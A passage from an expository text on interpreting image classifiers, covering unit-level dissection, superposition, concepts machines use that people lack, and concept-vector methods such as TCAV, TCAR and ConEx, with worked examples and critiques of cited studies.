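Bau and colleagues found that the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer matched more distinct human concepts than random mixtures of those units did. An earlier study had reported that single units were no easier to interpret than random mixtures. If that were true in general, there would be little reason to name units rather than any other directions in the activation space. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation and reran Network Dissection, treating the 256 rotated axes as units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the number fell in both.

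The rotation destroys no information, because a network that reverses it first gives the same outputs as before. High accuracy therefore does not depend on nameable units. The fall shows that units match human categories much better than random directions do, so the privileged basis has an effect. But the experiment compared units only with random directions, so a well-chosen mixture of units might match "dog" better than any single unit does.

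This difference could easily be missed by looking at only a few striking images. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a rotated axis looked highly consistent, and the poorer match was visible only in the score over the whole dataset. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which random directions produced coherent-looking top examples about as often as trained units did.

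### Three features in two units

A polysemantic unit responds strongly to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activation space. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature has to overlap with the others.

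Suppose that a layer of the coffee classifier has two units and stores three features: twisting a lid, pouring and stirring. Shi and colleagues work through the general case, with the three directions at 120 degrees to one another. One such arrangement is

$$w_{\text{twist}}=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_{\text{pour}}=\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad w_{\text{stir}}=(-1,0)$$

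The activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. With every feature that is present at strength 1, the units take these values:

| What is present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twisting | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pouring | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Stirring | −1 | 0 |
| Twisting and pouring | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 has the value 0.5 for both twisting and pouring, so its value alone is not enough to tell which occurred. Later layers can distinguish them because they take input from both units. To recover a feature, they multiply the activations by its direction and apply ReLU. When the wearer only pours, the multiplication gives 1 for pouring and −0.5 for each of the other features, which ReLU turns into 0. The recovery is exact whenever only one feature is active, whatever its strength.

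This encoding fails when features occur together. When twisting and pouring are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. When all three features are present, the activations are the same as when none are, so no later layer can distinguish the two cases. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, about 99% of the inputs that contain any of the features contain only one.

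Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a real layer could in principle store far more features than it has units.

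Polysemantic units do not prove that a network represents more features than it has units. If two features have perpendicular directions halfway between the axes of two units, both units respond to both features, even though two units are enough to represent them separately. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues found another cause: random starting weights can assign several features to one unit even when there are more units than features, and some training methods preserve that assignment. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

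Some evidence from image networks is consistent with the idea that networks have too few units to give each concept its own. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet to 768 units, many more concepts had a matching unit, at nearly the same accuracy. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, produced few additional matches. The network may already have separated everything useful for recognising scenes, or AlexNet may be unable to separate any more.

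### Does a matching unit drive the decision?

Network Dissection can label a unit only with names on its list. A unit that responds to something missing from the list, whether or not people have a word for it, gets a poor score or a misleading label. For example, one AlexNet unit was labeled "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". A low count of matched units may therefore be due as much to gaps in the list as to the network.

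Overlap with a label also doesn't show whether the unit affects the output. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues tested this separately by setting chosen units of VGG-16 to zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing would give 50%). Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. With only those 20 left, the network reached 77.7% on ski resorts.

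These results are strong evidence that a few units carry most of the information for a class, but weaker evidence that the network recognises ski resorts by detecting snow. Setting a unit to zero removes all of its responses, so if the "snow" unit also responds to white walls or bright sky, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Chen and colleagues add that a unit can be active for a concept without holding most of the network's information about it.

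### Units in recent research

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 treats single units as poor objects of explanation. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards directions and other structures in activation space. They accept that a single unit can represent a concept where the basis is privileged, and they note that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further and lists the lack of a privileged basis among the fundamental limits of studying units. This is too strong as a general claim about vision networks, since AlexNet's units clearly outperformed random directions.

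In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object that Network Dissection looks only at units, depends on Broden's vocabulary, and treats matching a concept as the same thing as being interpretable to people. They instead tested people on directions found by sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

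In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure how polysemantic units in the image network ResNet-50 are. For each unit, they grouped the 50 image patches that activated it most and checked whether the groups had distinct class labels and descriptions. Units in the last block of layers scored higher on their index than those in the block before. However, the index's test of whether the groups are tighter than chance would produce is unsound, because it compares the patches with rotated copies of the same data, and rotation leaves all the distances unchanged. The index also requires the groups to have names, so a unit that responds to several nameless patterns would get a low score.

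Some researchers still try to explain single units. *NeuronScope* (2026) presents a system that groups the texts that strongly activate a unit in a language model and describes each group separately. For unit 1 in the coffee example, this might produce the descriptions "twisting a lid" and "pouring". Both would be correct, but someone who saw the value 0.5 still could not tell which had happened.

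Directions would resolve that ambiguity, because twisting and pouring have different ones, but a direction need not correspond to anything people can name.

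## Do classifiers rely on patterns for which people have no concept?

A direction in the coffee classifier's activation space can be hard to interpret for two reasons. If it represents pouring, people already have the concept, and the gap is one of translation: someone only needs to find the right label. Or it might respond to a faint vibration that happens to be more common when people make coffee. Nobody perceives that vibration or has a word for it, so there is no label to find, and a better translation tool cannot close this gap of content.

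Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe the difference using two overlapping sets, the concepts machines have ($M$) and the concepts people have ($H$). The translation problem concerns concepts in both sets ($M\cap H$), and the content problem concerns concepts that only machines have ($M-H$). Hewitt and colleagues expect even shared concepts to differ on close inspection, so one explanation may face both problems. Most of the evidence for patterns outside $H$ comes from images, where researchers can alter a picture and check whether people notice.

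### Detail too fine to see

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next, which people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) kept only the high frequencies of images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained and tested networks on the result. Accuracy exceeded 50%, although the remaining detail was so faint that it had to be rescaled for printing. Detail that people can barely see therefore contains enough information to identify many objects. The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on ordinary photographs would use that detail, because these networks had nothing else to learn from.

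*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents eight test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training correctly labelled each original and its high-frequency part, but mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost identical to the original. The researchers selected these examples, though, and another of their experiments suggests that networks rely mostly on visible patterns in ordinary photographs. Networks trained only on low-frequency images correctly labelled 62% to 77% of ordinary test images, depending on the cut-off. Networks trained only on high-frequency images correctly labelled 9% to 20%, where guessing gives 10%, though part of that failure probably comes from the mismatch between training and test images.

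How much a network depends on fine detail also varies with its training. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) reports that a standard network had an accuracy of 18.6% on severely blurred CIFAR-10 images, while one trained to rely on low frequencies had an accuracy of 78.3%.

The clearest case I know of a classifier that depends on invisible detail involves fake faces.

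Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, trained a classifier to separate photographs of real people from faces generated by a neural network. It was 99.97% accurate. When they smoothed away the fine detail but kept the edges, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The smoothed pictures also differed from its training data, which can lower accuracy on its own. But the real and fake faces differed clearly in their high frequencies, and smoothing removed most of that difference.

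### Elephant skin on a cat

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether classifiers rely on texture, which people can see but seldom rely on. They generated images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories. When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50.

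This reliance on texture came largely from the training data. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, placed the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every training image with the style of a random painting. On these images, the restricted network's top-five accuracy was only 10%. When a ResNet-50 trained on them gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 81% of the time.

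*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes several flaws in this test. The borrowed texture covered more area than the shape because it also filled the background, and it included colours and bits of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using 9 pieces for global shape and 36 for local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter.

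| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape. The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because, by their own measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 36-piece shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing rows is safer: when texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%. That network therefore depended on texture much more than people do, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

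Recent results on whether current models rely on texture or shape are mixed. CLIP's results are close to people's in every column, but *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds that standard vision encoders still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. *BareBones* (2026) tests models that combine vision and language on images without any colour or surface detail. Shape scores need careful interpretation, since *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) shows that removing texture from the background of the test images can raise a network's score as much as training on stylised images does.

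Even where the texture bias is real, it is weak evidence that classifiers rely on patterns for which people have no concept. People have a concept of elephant skin, so an explanation that used those words would be readable and true, although it might surprise someone who expected the network to recognise elephants by their trunks.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

Stronger evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that people see no difference, although the classifier's answer changes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change patterns that really do help to predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ from an input to a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if,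 for some $\rho>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho$$

It is robustly useful if it still predicts the class after the worst alteration $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, so that for some $\gamma>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting an image's label, but a tiny alteration to the image can reverse what the feature indicates. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour ears or tails over such patterns.

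To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for each training image. They altered the image imperceptibly until a standard classifier assigned it to that class, then relabelled it to match. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this apparently mislabelled set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training.

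A little visible information might have leaked into the random labels, so in another version every image of a given class received the same wrong label. All dogs might be labeled as cats, for example. A network that learned the visible features of this set would systematically misclassify ordinary images, yet accuracy on them was still 43.7% and 64.4%. This is hard to explain unless the alterations contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs. The experiment does not measure how often a normally trained network depends on these patterns, because such a network can also use visible features.

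Later papers dispute what the patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, some of the apparent gap of content is a gap of translation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in the way natural image features are, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses specific to one set of weights. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that a classifier has learned a hidden pattern.

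### When a familiar word is the wrong word

Suppose a tool has to explain the fake-face classifier in everyday language. The heatmap covers almost the whole picture, and the nearest familiar phrase might be "unnatural skin". A reader would understand this and expect the classifier to miss a fake with flawless skin and catch a slightly smoothed fake with bad skin. Both expectations are wrong if the classifier depends on pixel-level detail.

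It is harder to notice when a pattern only partly matches a human concept. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", an activation in a language network that tracked the sentiment of sentences reasonably well. Hewitt and colleagues think the name encourages people to assume that the activation matches the human idea of sentiment. They would call it sentiment$_M$, as a reminder that the differences between the two have yet to be found.

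Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful as long as models rely on non-robust features. That is right if an explanation has to name something people can see. But one could truthfully describe what the face classifier relies on as "fine detail across the whole picture, which smoothing removes". Readers could then predict what smoothing will do, even though they still can't see the detail.

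### Removing the cues people cannot see

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars propose preventing the model from learning imperceptible cues so that its explanations don't include them. They smoothed all the face images before training, and the new classifier's heatmaps highlighted mismatched earrings, odd teeth and bubble-like blemishes. They showed 84 people pairs of heatmaps and asked which was closer to each person's own idea of why the image was fake. The new heatmaps received 71% of the votes.

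That question measures plausibility. Most participants also felt that they had become better at spotting fakes, but the study did not test whether they had. The more basic objection is that the new heatmaps explain a different classifier and do not make the original's behaviour any clearer. The drop in accuracy from 99.97% to 98.57% also means nearly fifty times as many errors. Finally, the approach works only if fakes contain visible flaws. If a better face generator left none, such as odd teeth or earrings, a classifier trained on smoothed images would have nothing to learn.

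### Training towards human judgments of similarity

Instead of removing particular cues, developers can train a network to group images as people do. A common way to collect the judgments is to show people three images and ask for the odd one out. If they pick $c$, they regard $a$ and $b$ as the most similar pair, and training can add the loss

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ab}}}{e^{s_{ab}}+e^{s_{ac}}+e^{s_{bc}}}$$

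where $s_{ab}$ is the similarity between the network's activations for $a$ and $b$. The loss is low when the network's most similar pair is the one people chose.

There is reason to expect training of this kind to matter. Muttenthaler and colleagues, cited by Burgert and colleagues, argue that agreement with human conceptual structure depends more on the training signal than on model size. CLIP's results also suggest that the training signal matters, although CLIP learns from captions rather than similarity judgments.

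The objection is that the loss constrains only the distances between images, not the reasons for them. Rotating a network's activations would not change its answer on any triplet, so a network could agree with people without having a single unit that anyone could name. It could also place two dogs close together because of a pattern people can't see. A later section considers whether agreement about similarity predicts more readable features. Human groupings are also a poor target when a classifier is useful because it detects something people miss.

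### Teaching people new concepts

Hewitt and colleagues would rather extend the human vocabulary. They argue that a new word avoids the false associations of an old one, and that people can combine it with words they already know. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model, and trained only the numbers that represent the word. One new word, good$_M$, was meant to capture Gemma's own standard of quality. They had Gemma score several of its answers to each request and trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good$_M$" answers, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good$_M$" ones.

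One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to define "house" each time. A more serious difficulty is that people may have a word without understanding it. The experiment showed that Gemma's output changed with the word, but did not test whether people could predict which answers Gemma would count as good$_M$. It also involved a language model, which can use the word in a sentence, unlike an ordinary image or sensor classifier.

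Chess offers better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, for directions that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept directions that could improve another network's play and were less typical of human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions, and all four improved. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title.

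The main experiment had no control group, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A grandmaster might also find AlphaZero's move using a different rule from the one the direction represents. Still, the result makes it plausible that experts can learn some concepts in $M-H$. Other work suggests that chess networks may use many concepts in $M-H$. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. The deeper layers may have replaced those concepts, or may merely store them in a form harder to read.

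People can't learn to recognize a visual cue they can't see. Chess does not test this limit, because a grandmaster can see every piece on the board. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already understands. Someone who wants to learn the fake-face classifier's cue first needs software that amplifies the fine detail enough to make it visible.

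## How can a concept supplied by people be located in a trained classifier?

The AlphaZero researchers began with directions in a network's activations and tested whether people could learn them, but one can also begin with a concept. Someone who wants to know whether the coffee classifier responds to pouring can collect recordings of people pouring, find the direction in the network's activations that separates these from other recordings, and check whether the score for "making coffee" rises along it. Kim and colleagues called this method testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It requires no retraining, and the concept need not be one of the classifier's labels.

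### From examples to a score

The user gathers examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. A few examples can be enough. Using 30 search-engine pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to an image network's "dumbbell" score than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with an earlier finding that images synthesized to activate the dumbbell unit show an arm holding the weight.

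The user also picks a layer $l$. If $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations of that layer for input $x$, a linear classifier learns weights $v$ and a constant $b$ such that, as far as possible,

$$v\cdot f_l(x)+b>0 \ \text{ for concept examples}, \qquad v\cdot f_l(x)+b<0 \ \text{ for random ones}$$

The boundary between the two sets is flat, and $v$ is perpendicular to it, pointing toward the concept's side. The concept activation vector (CAV) is $v$ scaled to length 1.

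The remaining steps measure how the classifier's output changes along $v$. Let $h_k$ be the function that computes the score for class $k$ from the activations of layer $l$. The sensitivity of input $x$ to the concept is the directional derivative

$$S(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{h_k(f_l(x)+\epsilon v)-h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_k(f_l(x))\cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the inputs $X_k$ of class $k$ for which it is positive:

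$$\mathrm{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

In this hypothetical example, layer $l$ of the coffee classifier has two units, and the CAV for pouring is (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the calculation for five recordings of people making coffee. The last column repeats it for a vector about 16 degrees from this CAV, which a different set of random recordings might have produced.

| Recording | Gradient of the "making coffee" score | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity along (0.8, 0.6) |
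| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| **TCAV score** | | **0.8** | **0.6** |

With the first vector, a small step in the pouring direction raises the class score for four of the five recordings. Users read a fraction near 1 as a positive influence, near 0.5 as no influence, and near 0 as a negative influence.

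A linear classifier will return some direction for any two sets of images, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer this removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" in zebras. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a comparison with the scores of random concepts, whose examples are also random images. I think this is safer, because if the same 30 meaningless pictures are used as the concept in all 500 runs, the vectors share whatever happens to set those pictures apart, and their scores could consistently exceed 0.5. Scores from many different random sets show how much the result can vary by chance.

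Another weakness of TCAV is that it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Recording 3 has a sensitivity close to zero, but it moved the TCAV score by 0.2 when the vector tilted. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that more examples do not always fix this. The CAV stabilizes, but if the concept has no real influence, the sensitivities stay near zero and their signs remain random. The paper replaces each yes-or-no vote with $\Phi(\alpha S(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha=1$, the two vectors in the table score 0.63 and 0.65. The paper also recommends training one CAV on all the available examples instead of dividing them among many.

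### What does a high score establish?

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could measure independently. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets of these pictures with different proportions of wrong captions. A network that relies on the picture should remain accurate when the captions are removed. By that standard, all four relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, both the accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the picture were higher in networks trained with more wrong captions.

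Fifty people looked at heatmaps from two of these networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yeh and colleagues write that people were almost always right when they had TCAV scores, but the original paper doesn't describe such a test.

Kim and colleagues used the scores to examine a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give these aneurysms less weight, a more specific correction than a heatmap of the retina would have allowed.

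These results concern a classifier's sensitivity to a direction, not whether the direction represents the concept the user named it after. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) trained linear classifiers of the kind that yield CAVs to detect 148 objects from the activations of ResNet-50. For each object, such as a horse, it then collected 50 images that did not contain the object but that the classifier had wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to distinguish these from other images. Although the second classifiers had seen no examples of their objects, they detected them with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the original classifiers and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the original and second classifiers' vectors was 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For "sink" and "toilet" it was 0.44.

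Some of that similarity arises because the first classifier selected the training images for the second. A false horse may also be a cow, which looks like a horse in many ways. But the accuracies still show that a vector can detect a concept well without representing it. A CAV for pouring, trained on kitchen recordings, might represent standing at a counter with one arm raised. If the class score rises along that vector, the classifier may be responding to the posture rather than to what people mean by "pouring".

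A high score also leaves open how much of the decision the concept explains. Yeh and colleagues point out that several concepts can be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one is missing from the user's list. They measure this with a completeness score,

$$\eta=\frac{a_c-a_r}{a_f-a_r}$$

where $a_f$ is the classifier's accuracy, $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $a_c$ is the best accuracy possible when the rest of the network receives only information about the listed concepts. If the class depends on whether an odd number of ten independent features are present, a list of all ten concepts has a completeness of 1. A list of nine has a completeness of 0.

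### A difference of means

Even when the concept does have a direction of its own, a linear separator can miss it. Imagine that stripes raise unit 1 by 1 and leave unit 2 unchanged, while unrelated variation in the images moves both units together, with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the best separator is

$$v\propto\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

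where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations with and without stripes. Subtracting unit 2 cancels much of the unrelated variation in unit 1, so it helps to tell the two sets apart, but it also turns the vector 39 degrees away from the effect of the stripes. If a class score rises with unit 2 and ignores unit 1, stripes have no effect on it. The derivative along the separator is nevertheless negative for every input. The TCAV score is then 0, and a user would conclude that stripes count against the class.

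Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe this problem and propose to fit the activations from the concept label, instead of the label from the activations. When the label is simply present or absent, this reduces to

$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-$$

which is (1, 0) in the example, as it should be. To test the idea, they compared images with and without a known concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin, so that they could calculate its true direction. In every convolutional layer of the image network VGG-16, the difference of means was closer to that direction than the separator was. The separator was better at detecting whether the concept was present, and Pahde and colleagues recommend keeping it for that purpose.

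They also trained networks on artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular beak. The difference of means gave the strongest possible TCAV result for all three networks, while separators gave weaker results for two of them. This test is less convincing because it measures only how far a score lies from 0.5, so a vector that pointed the wrong way and scored 0 would also get the strongest possible result.

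According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the variance of a vector computed from means falls in proportion to $1/N$ with $N$ random images, the same rate as for separators. The vector can still mix the concept with its surroundings. If all the pouring recordings come from kitchens and the random ones do not, the difference between their means includes features of the kitchen.

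### Concepts without a single direction

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, question whether a concept must have a single direction. Their example is a classifier of tigers, zebras, lions and cows. To put numbers on it, suppose a layer with two units places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the rest, so the classifier can identify all four animals correctly. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups have their mean at (0, 0).

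Instead of a direction, Crabbé and van der Schaar look for a region. With equal numbers $N$ of positive examples $p_n$ and negative examples $q_n$, they define the density of a concept at a point $h$ in the activation space as

$$\rho(h)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\kappa\big(h,f_l(p_n)\big)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\kappa\big(h,f_l(q_n)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ is a measure of closeness. The density is positive where concept examples predominate, which here means around both the tigers and the zebras. In practice, a classifier with a curved boundary marks out the region $H_C$, and the new score, called TCAR, is the share of a class that falls inside:

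$$\mathrm{TCAR}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : f_l(x)\in H_C\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested regions on handwritten digits, photographs of birds, and single heartbeats from ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. Regions detected concepts more accurately than linear separators, especially in the later layers. They also compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that humans had labeled as showing the concept. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

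"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR reflects the association between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV, but the comparison is unfair to TCAV. TCAR estimates how often a concept is present in a class, so it should agree with a count of the examples that contain the concept. The class score does not appear in TCAR's formula, so replacing every layer after $l$ with random weights would not change TCAR. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction, and TCAR addresses only the former. If most photographs of cows contain grass, "grass" will have a high TCAR score for cows even if the classifier ignores it.

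### ConEx: from text to concept maps

With TCAV, somebody has to think of each concept and find pictures of it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps for image classifiers. The language model GPT-4o proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" and "friendly expression" for the golden retriever. A segmentation model, GroundedSAM, then tries to outline each attribute in photographs of the class. The method keeps an attribute if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of those photographs and the outlined regions cover enough of the object. This left 348 concepts for a set of bird photographs and 189 for a set of dog photographs.

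For every concept, ConEx takes 100 outlined segments that show it and 100 that show other concepts, and computes a difference of means. It masks out the rest of each photograph, which should keep much of the background out of the vector. To find a concept in a new image, it averages the vector over positions to get one weight $c_{k,j}$ for each feature map $A^j$, and computes

$$M_k(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j c_{k,j}\,A^j(x)\Big)$$

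This has the same form as Grad-CAM, except that the weights come from the concept instead of the class. After rescaling, ConEx multiplies the map by a second one that shows which regions contributed to the class score. The result is meant to show where the concept is present and also matters. The final heatmap adds up the maps for all of a class's concepts, weighted by

$$w_k=\frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)}$$

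where $p_c(x)$ is the predicted probability of the class and $p_c(x\setminus k)$ is the probability after the program blanks out the concept's region. If blanking out a hornbill's "yellow beak" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. That is evidence that something in the region matters, but the blanking removes the beak's shape along with its colour, so the word "yellow" may be doing no work.

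Elisha and colleagues propose two scores for checking concept vectors. Vector-Concept Match is the average cosine similarity between a concept's vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept. Concept-Class Match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the class score. On ResNet-50, ConEx had a Vector-Concept Match of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the best of three earlier methods. Over three networks, vectors built from whole photographs averaged 0.59, compared with 0.68 for those built from segments.

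Neither score can confirm that the name is right. GroundedSAM outlines both the training and test segments, so if it regularly includes part of the head with the beak, the same mistake will affect both the vector and the test. Concept-Class Match has a more basic flaw as a measure of quality, because if a classifier ignores eye colour, an accurate vector for "blue eyes" should have a match near zero with every class and would therefore score poorly.

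A test on artificial birds is a better check, because researchers can remove a part of the bird and measure how far the class score falls. ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness, the highest of the six methods tested. The scale runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no relation, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28 between the importance ConEx gave each part and the effect of removing it.

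Fifty-eight people took part in a study of whether the concepts were understandable. Each person saw an image with one concept highlighted and five candidate concepts from the same class, each illustrated by example segments. They chose up to three candidates that best matched the highlighted concept, or none. They also judged whether each candidate was recognisable and described it in one or two words. The comparison methods, ACE and MCD, find concepts in images without starting from words.

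| | ACE | MCD | ConEx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection accuracy | 58% | 34% | 72% |
| Concepts judged recognisable | 50% | 62% | 70% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

People recognised the ConEx concepts more often and agreed more about what to call them. This is good evidence that the concepts are readable, as they should be, since they begin as phrases. But the study does not show that participants understood the classifier's decisions, because someone who knows nothing about the classifier can match one picture of a beak to another.

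### The same concept in other pictures

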